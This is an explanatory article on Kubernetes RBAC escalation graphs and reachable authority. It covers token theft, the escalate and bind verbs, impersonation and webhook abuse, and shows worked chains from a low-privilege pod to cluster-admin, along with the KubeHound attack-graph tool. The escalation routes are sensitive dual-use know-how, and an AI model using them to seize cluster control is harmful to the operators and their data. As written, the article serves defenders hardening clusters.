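# Kubernetes RBAC escalation graphs and reachable authority in container clusters

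## How permissions work in a Kubernetes cluster

Kubernetes is an open-source system for running programs across a group of machines, called a cluster. Each machine in the cluster is a node. The programs run in containers, which package them with the files they need and partly isolate them from whatever else runs on the same machine. Requests to start, inspect, change or delete things in the cluster go to a central program, the API server. The server usually allows or refuses these requests using role-based access control (RBAC), in which an administrator writes permissions into roles and gives the roles to people and programs.

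A program can often obtain more permissions than its roles grant. Some permissions let it act under a second identity, which has its own permissions, and those may let it act under a third. An escalation graph maps these chains, and security teams compute such graphs to find harmless-looking programs that could gain control of the whole cluster in a few steps. The calculation depends on how identities, tokens and roles work, which is easiest to follow in a small example.

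### A bookshop on three nodes

For example, an online bookshop might run on a cluster of three nodes. Its pods run in *shop*, a namespace, which is a named division of the cluster. A pod is the smallest unit Kubernetes runs, and consists of one or more containers together on one node. The *web* pod serves the pages. The *orders* pod takes payments and needs a database password, which is stored in a secret, a Kubernetes object for confidential values. The *indexer* pod starts a new pod every night to rebuild the search index, and the *backup* pod copies configuration to storage outside the cluster. The company's accounts department has its own namespace, *billing*.

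Every node runs a program called the kubelet, which starts the containers of the pods assigned to that node. The kubelet also fetches the secrets those pods need and places them inside the containers, so *orders* gets its password without permission to request secrets from the API server. The *indexer* pod, however, has to request a new pod from the API server, which must identify the source of the request. The pod therefore has a service account, the identity a pod uses when it sends requests to the API server.

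A service account belongs to one namespace. Kubernetes creates one named *default* in every namespace and assigns it to any pod that doesn't specify another, as Kubernetes' *Service Accounts* explains. Both *web* and *orders* run under *default*, which starts with almost no permissions, only the right to discover which APIs the server offers. Kubernetes has no equivalent object for human users. It takes a username as a string from whatever system authenticates the person.

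### The path of a request

When the nightly request to create a pod arrives, the API server first authenticates it. The request carries a token, a signed text that names the service account. The server checks the token's signature, expiry time, and intended audience, and whether the objects it refers to still exist. If authentication fails, the server returns a 401 error. By default, a request without any credentials goes forward under the username system:anonymous, according to Kubernetes' *kube-apiserver*.

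The server then decides whether to authorize the request using a short list of attributes, chiefly the username and its groups, the verb (such as get, list, create or delete), the type of resource, and the namespace. Kubernetes' *Authorization* describes a chain of authorizers that the server checks in order. The first to allow or deny the request determines the outcome, and if all of them abstain, the server refuses the request with a 403 error. RBAC is one authorizer in this chain, and it can only allow or abstain. Members of the built-in system:masters group bypass RBAC restrictions altogether.

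None of those attributes describes the contents of the pod that *indexer* is trying to create. As a result, *KubeFence* (2025), a paper on hardening the Kubernetes API, notes that a user with access to a type of resource can use or abuse all of its features. An RBAC rule can allow pods to be created in *shop*, but it cannot allow only pods that run the search indexer. It cannot even limit creation to pods with a certain name, because the server may not yet know the new pod's name when it authorizes the request.

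Admission control fills part of this gap. Its modules run after authorization and read the object itself. Some can modify the object, and any of them can reject it. The PodSecurity module, active by default, compares each new pod with the standard that administrators have set for the namespace, and can reject a pod that requests privileged access to its node. According to the Kubernetes documentation, requests to get, list or watch objects bypass admission control, so an identity that may read secrets under RBAC faces no later check. The request from *indexer* is a write, so the modules do check it. If they all accept it, the server stores the new pod and a kubelet starts it.

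### Roles and bindings

An RBAC role is a list of rules, each pairing verbs with resources. A binding gives the role to users, groups or service accounts. Kubernetes' *Using RBAC Authorization* defines two kinds of role and two kinds of binding. A Role holds permissions within one namespace, while a ClusterRole belongs to no namespace and can also cover cluster-wide resources such as nodes. The binding determines where the permissions apply. A RoleBinding grants them only in its own namespace, even if it refers to a ClusterRole, while a ClusterRoleBinding grants them across the whole cluster. A single ClusterRole for reading secrets can therefore let one team read the secrets in the *shop* namespace and another team read every secret in the cluster.

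Google Cloud's *Best practices for GKE RBAC*, a guide to the company's hosted version of Kubernetes, recommends a Role with a RoleBinding for access to one namespace, and a ClusterRole with a RoleBinding in each namespace for access to several. It recommends a ClusterRoleBinding only for access that must cover every namespace.

A RoleBinding can name a service account from another namespace. Suppose the bookshop's administrators want *backup*, a service account in *shop*, to copy the secrets in *billing* as well. They create a Role in *billing* that allows reading secrets, and a RoleBinding in *billing* that grants this Role to *backup*. This is ordinary practice, but an administrator who inspects only the roles and bindings in *shop* won't see that *backup* can read the secrets in *billing*.

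RBAC has no deny rules, so an identity holds every permission that any binding grants it, directly or through a group. To take a permission away from an identity, an administrator must find every role and binding that supplies it. Groups make this harder because each service account belongs to one group for its namespace and another for the whole cluster, and a role bound to either group also applies to service accounts added to that group later.

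### How a pod gets its token

Kubernetes' *Managing Service Accounts* describes how a pod gets a service account token. When a pod is created, an admission control module assigns it the *default* service account if it names none, and rejects it if the account it names does not exist. Unless the pod's or the account's configuration disables this, the module also adds a volume for a token. The kubelet on the pod's node then requests a token from the API server, writes it into the volume, and replaces it before it expires. Any container that mounts the volume can read the token, as can an intruder who takes over the container, and the API server treats whoever presents the token as the service account.

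Earlier versions of Kubernetes kept these tokens in secrets, and they never expired. The proposal to replace them, Kubernetes' *Bound Service Account Tokens* (2019), noted that a stolen token worked for as long as the service account existed, and that any component that could see an account's secrets was at least as powerful as the account. A token now carries the name and unique identifier of one pod, and the API server rejects it soon after someone deletes that pod. Administrators can still make a permanent token by hand and keep it in a secret, though the Kubernetes project advises against it. The bookshop's *billing* namespace contains such a token for the *ledger* service account, and an accounting package outside the cluster uses it.

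Binding a token to a pod limits how long the token works, but a copy still works from any machine that can reach the API server. Although the token records the node on which the pod runs, the server does not check that requests come from that node.

A service account token may also last longer than the documented default of one hour. To support old client programs that read their token once at startup and never reload it, the 2019 proposal had the injected volume request a duration between one and two hours, which the server would recognise and silently extend to a year. The current documentation shows a request for 3,607 seconds, which is consistent with this. Tenable's *1.2.30 Ensure that the --service-account-extend-token-expiration parameter is set to false* reproduces benchmark guidance that still lists the extension as the default and advises turning it off. Where it is left on, the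 token in practice stays valid until its pod is deleted, and some pods run for months.

### What a node may ask for

The kubelet needs its own credentials to fetch secrets and tokens for the pods on its node. According to Kubernetes' *kubelet authorizer*, every kubelet in version 1.6 could read every secret in the cluster and modify every node and pod object. An intruder who captured one machine could therefore read confidential data unrelated to that machine. Ordinary policy rules could not fix this, because what a kubelet should be allowed to access depends on which pods are running on its node. The Kubernetes developers concluded that they would probably need a separate authorizer with hard-coded rules.

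According to Kubernetes' *Using Node Authorization*, a kubelet may now read its own node object, the pods on its node, and the secrets and settings related to those pods. It may request service account tokens only for pods on that node. The NodeRestriction admission module requires each such token to be bound to a pod, and limits the kubelet's changes to its own node object and its own pods. It also stops the kubelet from altering certain labels that administrators use to keep sensitive workloads on chosen nodes. Without that rule, an attacker who controlled a node could change its labels to attract sensitive pods. Kubernetes 1.36 does not enable NodeRestriction by default, so whoever sets up the cluster has to turn it on.

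Even with both limits in force, an attacker who controls a node has the token of every pod on it. If *backup* shares a node with *web*, an attacker who breaks into *web* and gets out of its container onto the node (a container escape) can use *backup*'s token to read the secrets of *billing*. If *backup* runs on another node, the same break-in gives the attacker much less access, even though the roles and bindings are the same.

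### Reachable authority

The role that *indexer* holds has one written permission, to create pods in *shop*. But whoever creates a pod also chooses the service account it runs under. Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices* therefore states that permission to create pods in a namespace implicitly grants the API access of every service account there. This is an escalation edge, a link that lets whoever controls one identity, container or node gain another. Kubernetes' built-in *edit* role also creates such edges. It does not let its holder view or change roles and bindings, but according to the Kubernetes documentation, the holder can gain the access of any service account in the namespace.

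Reachable authority is everything an identity can do after following every escalation edge open to it. It can be defined as a fixed point, a result that further rounds of the same calculation leave unchanged. Begin with a set that contains one identity. Add every identity that the permissions of the set's members, pooled together, make it possible to obtain. Repeat until a pass adds nothing, then take the union of all the members' permissions. If *S*ₖ is the set after *k* passes, and *Y*(*S*) stands for the identities that the pooled permissions of *S* yield, then

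*S*ₖ₊₁ = *S*ₖ ∪ *Y*(*S*ₖ),

and the calculation ends at the first *k* for which *S*ₖ₊₁ = *S*ₖ. Containers and nodes can join the set in the same way, each bringing the credentials that an intruder would find on it.

For the bookshop, suppose that PodSecurity prevents new pods in *shop* from getting at their node, and leave container escapes aside. Starting from *indexer*, the passes go like this:

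| Pass | Identity added | How the set obtains it | What it may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | *indexer* | given | create pods in *shop* |
| 1 | *default* | a new pod can run under it | almost nothing |
| 1 | *backup* | a new pod can run under it | read secrets in *billing* |
| 2 | *ledger* | its permanent token is in a *billing* secret | list and delete jobs in *billing* |
| 3 | none | | |

So a program that rebuilds a search index can delete the accounts department's month-end jobs. The union should also include implied permissions, not just explicit ones. A new pod can mount any secret in its namespace, so the database password is within reach even though no identity in the table has explicit permission to read secrets in *shop*.

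An analysis has to pool the permissions of all the identities an intruder controls, because some escalations take two permissions that the intruder may hold under different identities. For example, one identity may be able to request a client certificate and another to approve the request. Following edges outward from each identity separately would miss this escalation.

The process stops because each pass except the last adds at least one identity, and a cluster has finitely many. With *n* identities, at most *n* − 1 passes can add any. The process still stops if an intruder can keep creating service accounts, because a new account has only the permissions that existing bindings give to its name or groups. There are finitely many bindings, so the calculation needs to cover only finitely many distinct cases.

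The order in which identities are added does not change the final set either. Suppose two analysts add identities one at a time, in different orders, until they can add no more, and finish with sets *A* and *B*. If *A* contains identities that *B* lacks, consider the first of these that the first analyst added. Everything the first analyst had collected before it is also in *B*, so *B* includes the permissions that yielded it. Extra permissions never remove a possibility, so the second analyst could also have added this identity and stopped too early. Hence *B* contains all of *A*, and by the same reasoning *A* contains all of *B*.

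This argument depends on RBAC rules only adding permissions, which they do because RBAC has no deny rules. Other authorizers and admission control can reject requests, but if those rejections stay the same throughout, they only remove some edges before the calculation begins. Order can still matter in a real intrusion, since an intruder who deletes a pod before copying its token loses that token. The fixed point is the authority an intruder can reach if they avoid such mistakes and the cluster doesn't otherwise change.

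The calculation of reachable authority treats permissions as fixed, so it can fail if an identity can rewrite roles without restriction. The Kubernetes API server guards against this by letting an identity create or change a role only if it already holds every permission in that role at the same scope. A similar rule covers bindings. Under these rules, an identity that edits roles can pass authority to others but cannot add to its own, so the calculation remains valid.

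The verb *escalate* exempts an identity from the guard on roles, and *bind* exempts it from the guard on bindings. If *ledger* could edit a ClusterRole that it already holds across the whole cluster, and also had *escalate* on that role, it could write every verb on every resource into it. The next pass would add every identity, and the calculation could stop there because *ledger* could reach everything. This would make *ledger* equivalent to a cluster admin, an identity that may do anything to any object in the cluster, and the chain from *indexer* to *ledger* would be a critical path. With *escalate* in a single namespace, the identity at first gets everything in that namespace only. Administrators can also restrict *bind* to a few named roles, which limits what its holder can grant itself.

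Administrators usually check what an identity can do with kubectl, the standard command-line client. Its "auth can-i" command reports whether an identity may perform a given action, and Kubernetes' *kubectl auth can-i* documents an option that lists all allowed actions in a namespace. Kubernetes' *SelfSubjectRulesReview*, which covers an API for producing such lists, cautions that a list may be incomplete, depending on how the server authorizes requests. Even a complete list would leave out permissions that an identity can gain by obtaining another identity's token. For example, the command correctly reports that *indexer* may not read secrets in *billing*, because the API server would refuse that request under *indexer*'s token. But *indexer* can get *backup*'s token by creating one pod in *shop*, and the server would accept the request under that token. Running the command for every identity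 in every namespace would therefore give only the starting permissions for calculating reachable authority, since no RBAC object records that creating a pod in *shop* lets an identity act as *backup*.

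## The permissions that Kubernetes itself warns about

Drawing an escalation graph requires knowing which permissions create escalation edges. Kubernetes publishes a list of eleven permissions that can let a user or service account gain more than its roles grant. One of them, nodes/proxy, gives its holder access to the kubelet's API, which can be used to run commands in the pods on a node. The other ten work through the API server. Some give their holder access to another identity or a node, and others let their holder weaken a check that would have blocked such access. Nearly all of them allow escalation only under some further condition, such as a secret containing a token, and a role does not show whether that condition holds.

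### The guard on roles and bindings

The verbs *escalate* and *bind* are on the list because they let an identity bypass the API server's check against granting permissions it lacks. According to the Kubernetes documentation, the API enforces this check, so it applies even in clusters that don't use the RBAC authorizer.

The guard also covers changes to existing bindings. An identity that may update bindings can't add itself to the one that grants the built-in *cluster-admin* role. It also can't switch a harmless binding to a stronger role, because the role is fixed when the binding is created. It would have to delete the binding and create another, which triggers the guard again.

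A new cluster needs a way around the guard, since its first administrator has to grant permissions that no one yet holds through a role. That administrator uses a credential in the system:masters group. After that, *bind* lets a person or program grant a role without holding every permission in it. They also need permission to create or update bindings, and they can grant the role only where that permission applies. In an example from the Kubernetes documentation, a user has *bind* on the built-in roles *admin*, *edit* and *view*, and may create bindings in one namespace. This user can grant those three roles only in that namespace. The user can also name themselves as the recipient, so a graph should treat anyone who may grant a role as already having it. An identity with *bind* on every ClusterRole and permission to create ClusterRoleBindings can give itself *cluster-admin*, so it is already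 equivalent to a cluster admin.

The bookshop's *ledger* could use *escalate* to gain full control by rewriting a role it already held. A new ClusterRole usually grants nothing until someone binds it, but it can take effect without a new binding if its rules are copied into a role that is already bound. A controller does this for ClusterRoles with certain labels, copying their rules into *view*, *edit* or *admin* so that these built-in roles can cover new types of resource. An identity that holds *view* across the cluster and has both *create* and *escalate* on ClusterRoles could label a new role in this way and receive its rules through *view*. A tool that looks only for identities able to update their own roles would miss this edge.

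Administrators remove these edges by withholding *escalate* and limiting *bind* to roles they would willingly give the holder. Google Cloud goes further and advises against giving any service account a role that can create or change RBAC objects. Wildcards can undo these restrictions, because a rule that allows every verb on ClusterRoles includes *escalate* and *bind* without listing them, along with any verb that Kubernetes adds later.

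### What a new pod can use

In the bookshop, permission to create pods gave *indexer* every service account and secret in its namespace. A new pod can also mount the namespace's configuration objects and storage volumes. Kubernetes gives the same warning about workload resources that manage pods. A deployment, for instance, keeps a set number of identical pods running, and whoever creates the deployment chooses the pods' service account. An analyst searching for this edge therefore has to include identities that can create deployments, jobs or DaemonSets, even if they can't create pods directly.

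The value of the edge depends on what else is in the namespace. If the only service account is *default* and it has no added permissions, a new pod gives its creator access to the namespace's data and little more. The edge becomes dangerous when an administrator installs a program with broad permissions in a namespace where other people or programs already create pods. No existing role changes, but everyone who can create a pod there gains the new program's authority.

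An administrator can turn off automatic token mounting on a service account, but this doesn't remove the edge, because a pod's creator can turn it back on in the pod's settings, which override the account's. The Kubernetes documentation still recommends turning it off for pods that never call the API server, since this leaves an intruder in such a pod without a token.

Permission to create pods can also give someone control of a node. A privileged pod runs with few of the barriers that normally separate a container from its machine, so whoever creates one can take over the node and collect the tokens of the other pods there. The built-in PodSecurity admission module can remove this edge. It offers three levels: *privileged* allows everything, *baseline* blocks the known ways to gain control of a node, and *restricted* adds more hardening requirements. Administrators choose a level by labeling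 the namespace. An unlabeled namespace gets the cluster's default, which is *privileged* unless someone has configured another, so the module can be active and still reject nothing.

The label also sets a mode. Kubernetes' *Pod Security Admission* explains that only the *enforce* mode rejects pods, while *audit* adds a note to the audit log and *warn* shows the user a warning. A namespace can set a different level for each mode. For example, Kubernetes' *Enforce Pod Security Standards with Namespace Labels* shows a namespace that enforces *baseline* but warns and audits at *restricted*. Someone who noticed only the *restricted* labels would overestimate the protection.

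Even the *restricted* level leaves the other edges in place, because no level limits which service account a pod uses or which secrets in its namespace it mounts. An administrator can write a separate admission policy that rejects pods that use a powerful account. It is simpler to move that account, and the program that uses it, to a namespace where the untrusted identity can't create pods. Kubernetes recommends using separate namespaces for workloads that need different levels of trust and treating boundaries inside a namespace as weak.

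Writing a narrower role under another name is more effective than trimming the built-in *edit* role, because the API server restores missing permissions to its default roles whenever it starts. An administrator can turn off this restoration for individual roles.

The separation between namespaces depends on Kubernetes' own controllers working correctly. Last Week in Kubernetes Development's *Week Ending September 27, 2026* (2026) covered a flaw in the controller for StatefulSets, which manage pods that need stable names and storage. A user who could write both StatefulSets and the objects that record their earlier versions in one namespace could create a pod in another. The project rated the flaw as medium severity and fixed it in that month's patch releases, including 1.36.5 and 1.37.1. A graph of an unpatched cluster could leave out real edges if it confines every pod creator to its own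 namespace.

### Secrets, tokens and certificates

Permission to read secrets creates an escalation edge when a secret within its scope contains a credential for another identity. The verbs *get*, *list* and *watch* all reveal secrets' contents. The API server's responses to *list* and *watch* include each secret in full, so an administrator who grants *list* to let a program see the names of secrets also gives it their values.

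The built-in *view* role omits secrets for this reason. Kubernetes explains that reading them would give access to service account credentials in the namespace, and so to the API under those accounts. In a current cluster, that is true only for accounts with a permanent token, like *ledger* in the bookshop. Google Cloud advises administrators to use short-lived tokens, which removes the edge even for identities that keep their permission to read secrets. Those identities could still read passwords for databases and other outside systems. An identity that may both create and read secrets doesn't need an existing token. It can create a secret that requests a permanent token for a service account of its choice in the namespace, then read the result.

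If a program needs only one secret, its role can limit *get* to that secret by name. Google Cloud's guide says that a rule cannot grant *list* for named resources, but the Kubernetes documentation says that it can, provided the program's request selects the same name.

Requesting tokens is more direct, because it needs no pod and no stored credential. An identity with the *create* verb on serviceaccounts/token can ask the API server to issue a token for any existing service account that the permission covers. Unlike with pod creation, an administrator can limit this permission to particular accounts, because a token request is a subresource of an existing service account, whose name the server already knows. A deployment tool can therefore be allowed to request tokens for one account and no others. Withdrawing the permission later prevents new requests, but tokens already issued keep working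 until they expire or the server rejects them for another reason, such as the deletion of the account.

Certificates give access to identities outside the service account system. When a client authenticates with a certificate, the API server takes the username from the certificate's common name, as Kubernetes' *Authenticating* describes. Someone who can create certificate signing requests, and also approve them for the signer that issues client certificates for the API server, can obtain a certificate under almost any name, including the names of Kubernetes' own components. If administrators deleted a former employee's account but left its bindings, anyone who authenticates under that employee's username inherits the permissions.

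Administrators can remove this edge by reserving approval for people or programs that check the requested name. A bad approval is harder to undo than a bad binding because Kubernetes 1.36 cannot revoke a certificate. An intruder would therefore keep the new identity until the certificate expires, even after losing permission to approve requests.

### Storage, webhooks and labels

A PersistentVolume describes a piece of storage, which can be a directory on a node's disk. An identity that can create such volumes and run a pod that uses them can therefore read the node's files. According to the Kubernetes documentation, these may include other containers' data and the credentials of system services such as the kubelet.

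Pod Security admission does not block this route. The *baseline* level rejects a pod that mounts a directory from the node, but a pod that uses a PersistentVolume refers only to a claim, a separate request for storage that Kubernetes matches to a volume. Even *restricted* allows claims, and the module does not check the volume bound to the claim. The control is therefore in RBAC. Kubernetes advises allowing only trusted administrators and storage provisioners to create volumes, and having everyone else create claims.

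Admission webhooks are programs that the API server consults before it accepts a change. A validating webhook can accept or reject an object, and a mutating webhook can also alter it. Administrators register webhooks in two types of API object, and an intruder who controls these registrations can direct the server to their own program, if the server can reach it over the network. The program could then read any object that passes through admission. It would receive each secret that someone created or updated, but it could not see existing secrets that stay unchanged, because read requests bypass admission control. A mutating webhook could also change a pod that someone else creates so that it runs the intruder's code under the pod's service account, even if the intruder has no permissions in that pod's namespace.

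An identity that controls webhook registrations can also delete them. If an administrator relies on a webhook to keep powerful service accounts out of untrusted pods, deleting the webhook's registration can restore that edge. Webhooks could not prevent this because they could not protect the objects that register them. Kubernetes 1.37, released in August 2026, has a beta feature that addresses the problem (Kubernetes, 2026). Administrators can put webhooks and admission policies in files that the API server loads from disk, and those webhooks and policies can block changes to the registrations in the API. An intruder would then need access to the server's files as well as its API.

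Permission to modify a namespace is similarly risky because the *enforce* level of Pod Security admission is a label on the namespace. An identity with this permission can lower the level to *privileged* and, if it can also create pods there, use a new pod to take over a node. Changing this label gains nothing without permission to create pods. Network policies, which limit traffic between pods, can also select namespaces by label, so relabelling a namespace may open connections that an administrator meant to block.

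The built-in *admin* role lets a team manage most resources in its namespace but not modify the namespace object, so it does not create this edge. A RoleBinding to *cluster-admin* does, because it grants full control of everything in the namespace, including the namespace object. An administrator might use such a binding to give a team complete control of one namespace, expecting the team's access to stop there. But the team could lower the enforced level, run a privileged pod and reach whatever else is on the same node.

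### Impersonation

Kubernetes lets an authorized client send a request under another identity, which the client names in the request. The API server authenticates the client and checks that it may impersonate that identity. It then replaces the client's details with those of the impersonated identity and authorizes the request as if that identity had sent it. According to Kubernetes' *User Impersonation*, an administrator might use this to test whether a policy refuses a particular user.

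The traditional permission for this is the verb *impersonate*. A role can limit it to certain users, groups or service accounts, but cannot limit what the holder does while impersonating them. Permission to impersonate users must come from a ClusterRoleBinding, because users do not belong to namespaces. A RoleBinding is enough to impersonate the service accounts in its namespace, but the holder can then use any permissions those accounts have in other namespaces. In the bookshop, an identity that could impersonate the service accounts of *shop* could act as *backup* and read the secrets in *billing*.

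The impersonate verb is more powerful when it also covers groups, because a request that impersonates a user can then name groups too. In an example from the Kubernetes documentation, the server rejects a user's attempt to prepare a node for maintenance, then accepts it when the user impersonates a member of system:masters. Members of that group bypass RBAC, so an identity that can impersonate any user and any group is equivalent to a cluster admin.

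Even so, Kubernetes recommends that administrators do their daily work from an account with few permissions and the right to impersonate a stronger one. This prevents accidents, since the administrator has to request the extra authority each time. It offers little protection against an intruder who takes over the account, because the intruder can request it too. Impersonation does have an advantage over handing out a token, because it ends as soon as someone removes the permission. The audit log also records both identities.

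Kubernetes' *KEP-5284* (2025), the design proposal for constrained impersonation, describes two kinds of program with a good reason to impersonate. A program on each node may need to read information about that node's pods, without access to every pod in the cluster. Another program may act as a deputy, carrying out users' requests under their names. With the old `impersonate` verb, either program could do anything the impersonated identity could do.

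Constrained impersonation splits the permission in two. One verb allows the program to impersonate an identity, and a second allows a particular action while impersonating. For instance, a program might be able to impersonate Jane, but only to list pods in one namespace. The server also checks that Jane herself may list them. Let *I*(*u*) be the identities that program *u* may impersonate, *A*(*u*) the actions it may take while doing so, and *P*(*v*) the permissions of identity *v*. The program then gains

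*G*(*u*) = *A*(*u*) ∩ ⋃ *P*(*v*), with the union taken over every *v* in *I*(*u*).

Under the old verb, *A*(*u*) contains every action, so the program can do everything that each identity it may impersonate can do. A graph that represents constrained impersonation as an ordinary edge overstates what the program can reach.

The formula also shows that the design can't assign different actions to different impersonated users. If an administrator wants a program to list pods as Jane and create secrets as Tom, the two grants give the program both identities and both actions, so it can also create secrets as Jane if Jane may do so. The proposal leaves this limit in place because RBAC checks each permission separately, and removing it would require changes to the authorization system. The proposal does separate the permissions for impersonating ordinary users, service accounts and nodes, so allowing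 an action for users doesn't also allow it for service accounts.

The server checks both permissions against the same client. An intruder who controls one account that may impersonate Jane and another that may list pods while impersonating users therefore cannot combine them in a single request. *Bind* has the same restriction, because the account that holds it must also be able to write the binding. But one account can create a certificate request and another can approve it, because these are separate calls to the server. A tool that pools the permissions of every account an intruder controls will report edges that don't exist unless it allows for this difference.

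Constrained actions can also be escalation edges. In one example in the Kubernetes documentation, a deputy program can impersonate a service account to create and change deployments in a *production* namespace. Whoever creates a deployment chooses the service account for its pods, so the deputy can gain the authority of every service account in *production*, even though its role allows it to impersonate only one.

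For programs that run on every node, one verb allows a service account to impersonate only the node its pod runs on. The server compares the requested node with the one recorded in the pod's token, so an intruder who copies the token can impersonate only that node. The Node Readiness Controller, a Kubernetes project that tracks whether nodes are ready, uses this verb for small reporting programs. Kubernetes' *Security* explains that broad permissions would let an intruder on one node change the reported status of every other node, and so influence where pods run. With constrained impersonation, each reporter can read its own node object and update its status, but can't change its labels or other settings.

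Constrained impersonation first appeared as an alpha feature in version 1.35 in December 2025 (Kubernetes, 2025). It became a beta feature, on by default, in version 1.36 in April 2026 (Kubernetes, 2026). The proposal lists no change of status for 1.37, the newest release, and schedules the feature to become stable in 1.38, which was still in preview on 23 November (Kubernetes, 2026). Before then, each of the two uses described in the proposal must be successfully adopted at least once.

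Old grants of the *impersonate* verb still work, because the server checks for that verb if the constrained permissions do not allow a request. Adding a constrained grant without removing the old one therefore does not reduce the program's reachable authority. To find leftover grants, administrators can check the server's metrics, which count impersonation under the old verb separately, and the audit log, which records the new verb whenever a constrained permission allowed the request. If the cluster is rolled back to a version without the feature, programs that rely only on constrained grants can no longer impersonate.

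### Four identities, one chain

Suppose another cluster has four service accounts. *Build*, in the *ci* namespace, compiles software and may create pods there. *Scanner*, also in *ci*, looks for badly stored passwords and may list secrets in every namespace. *Installer*, in the *platform* namespace, belongs to a deployment tool outside the cluster. The tool uses a permanent token, and a copy of that token is in a secret in *platform*. *Installer* may create ClusterRoleBindings and has *bind* on every ClusterRole. *Payments* may create jobs in the *bank* namespace, and no secret contains its token. Every namespace enforces the *restricted* level. The example leaves out *default* accounts and Kubernetes' own components.

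An intruder takes over *build*. The passes go as follows:

| Pass | Identity added | How the set obtains it | What it may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | *build* | given | create pods in *ci* |
| 1 | *scanner* | a new pod can run under it | list secrets in every namespace |
| 2 | *installer* | its permanent token is in a secret | bind any ClusterRole across the cluster |
| 3 | *payments* | *installer* can give itself *cluster-admin* | create jobs in *bank* |
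| 4 | none | | |

The set grows from one identity to four in three passes, the maximum number of passes for four identities. The set's reachable authority is everything in the cluster, so the chain from *build* to *installer* is a critical path. The intruder only has to create a pod, list secrets and create a binding through the API, and RBAC allows all three. Pod Security admission doesn't stop the pod, because the pod needs no special access to its node.

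Suppose the administrators delete the permanent token and have the deployment tool use short-lived ones that it never stores in the cluster. The first pass still adds *scanner*, but the second adds nothing, so the calculation stops at {*build*, *scanner*} and the critical path is gone. The intruder can still read every secret in the cluster, including any database passwords, because *scanner* keeps that permission.

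The administrators could have cut the chain elsewhere, with different results depending on which account the intruder controls first:

| Change | Identities reachable from *build* | Identities reachable from *scanner* |
|---|---|---|
| None | all four | all four |
| Move *scanner* to a namespace where *build* cannot create pods | *build* | all four |
| Delete the permanent token | *build*, *scanner* | *scanner* |
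| Limit *installer*'s *bind* to the *view* role | *build*, *scanner*, *installer* | *scanner*, *installer* |

Moving *scanner* works best against an intruder in *build*, who can no longer read secrets outside *ci*. But an intruder who breaks into *scanner* can still become a cluster admin. Deleting the token protects against that too. With both changes, each account can act only as itself, except *installer*, which still gives the equivalent of cluster admin to anyone who takes over the deployment tool.

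Limiting *bind* works only if the permitted role is weak enough. If the administrators chose *edit* instead of *view*, *installer* could give itself *edit* across the cluster and create a pod in *bank* that runs as *payments*. The third pass would then add *payments* again, without anyone binding *cluster-admin*.

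## KubeHound: computing attack paths across a cluster

Working out reachable authority by hand is manageable for four service accounts, but Datadog, a monitoring software company, runs tens of thousands of nodes and hundreds of thousands of pods. In October 2023 it released KubeHound, an open-source program that reads a cluster's configuration, draws the escalation edges as a graph and lets users search it for critical paths. Fox, Terriac and Schweisguth (2023) announced the program in *KubeHound*, arguing that defenders usually work from lists of risky settings, which don't show how one setting leads to another.

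*A Kubernetes Attack Graph Model*, a conference talk by Terriac, Fox and Schweisguth (2024), compares two containers that a scanner would both list as possible container escapes. One runs an internet-facing web application that doesn't need its extra privileges. The other runs an internal DNS service that does need them and that few people can reach. The first is clearly more urgent, but an administrator with only the list has to look up the context of each finding to know that. The engineers wanted a tool like BloodHound, which finds attack paths in Windows networks.

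The latest release as of July 2026 was version 1.6.7, from November 2025, according to DEV.co's *KubeHound*. It does the same job as the first release but has more types of edge. According to pkg.go.dev, a documentation site for Go software, version 1.2.0 added the edges for creating role bindings and version 1.5.1 added another container escape. Datadog's *KubeHound* (2024) describes how users can also run queries in a notebook, a web page that mixes text with working code.

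### Vertices and edges

KubeHound's graph has seven types of vertex: endpoint, container, pod, node, volume, identity and permission set (pkg.go.dev, *vertex*, 2024). An endpoint is an address and port where a container accepts connections. An identity is a user, group or service account. A permission set combines a role with the binding that grants it, so a role without a binding doesn't appear in the graph.

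Every edge means that an intruder who controls the first vertex can gain or use the second. The 2024 talk counted 26 kinds. They fall into a few groups:

| Group | Direction | Example | Precondition of the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | endpoint to container | ENDPOINT_EXPLOIT | the container exposes a network endpoint |
| Container escape | container to node | CE_NSENTER | the container is privileged and can see the node's processes |
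| Movement within a pod | container to container | SHARE_PS_NAMESPACE | the pod's containers can see one another's processes |
| Access to volumes | container or node to volume | VOLUME_ACCESS | a container on the node mounts a volume of a supported type |
| Stolen tokens | volume to identity | TOKEN_STEAL | the volume gives access to a service account token |
| Bindings | identity to permission set | PERMISSION_DISCOVER | a binding grants the role to the identity |
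| API permissions | permission set to pod, node or identity | POD_EXEC | the role allows running commands in pods |

Some of these preconditions are much weaker than others. KubeHound's reference page *ENDPOINT_EXPLOIT* lists only an exposed endpoint, which an intruder might exploit by means "known or unknown". Every path that starts at an endpoint therefore assumes the program behind it has a flaw. *PERMISSION_DISCOVER* describes an edge that involves no attack, because the identity already holds the permissions its binding grants.

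In the bookshop, suppose that *web* can escape to its node and that *backup* runs on the same node. An intruder could go from the public endpoint to the *web* container, the node, the volume with *backup*'s token, the *backup* identity, its permission to read secrets in *billing*, the *ledger* identity, and *ledger*'s permission to delete jobs. This seven-edge chain wouldn't count as a critical path in KubeHound, because critical paths must end at a critical asset. Terriac and colleagues explain that only certain cluster-wide roles, such as *cluster-admin*, are critical assets. A search for critical paths would therefore miss this chain, even though it lets an intruder delete the month-end accounts.

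The graph also leaves out several of the permissions that Kubernetes warns about. The edge types that pkg.go.dev lists for version 1.6.4 include none for impersonating another identity, requesting a service account token, approving a certificate, controlling webhooks or using nodes/proxy. The edge for pod creation requires a role that allows creating pods or has an equivalent wildcard, so it misses a role that allows only creating deployments, even though such a role gives access to the same service accounts. *VOLUME_ACCESS* supports only directories from the node and the projected volumes in which pods receive their tokens, so it doesn't cover a PersistentVolume that exposes a node's disk.

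Newer releases don't appear to fill these gaps. Kastl (2025) lists changes up to version 1.6.7 in *File kubehound.changes of Package kubehound* and mentions no new edge types. KubeHound can find only paths whose every step matches one of its edge types, although the talk promised "finding all of the attack paths".

KubeHound uses fixed lists of dangerous and safe locations to classify the directories that a container mounts from its node. The safe list includes several directories belonging to Datadog's own monitoring agent, so the developers evidently fitted it to the company's clusters. The safe list also covers everything under /var/run, where Docker keeps its control socket. A container that can write to that socket can usually take over the node, but KubeHound may draw no edge for it. The developers planned to let users supply their own lists.

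### From the API server to a query

KubeHound begins by requesting pods, roles, bindings and other objects from the API server. To avoid overloading the server, the collector sends at most 100 requests a second and receives at most 500 objects in each response. KubeHound can also read a saved dump of the cluster, so the person analysing the graph doesn't need access to the cluster.

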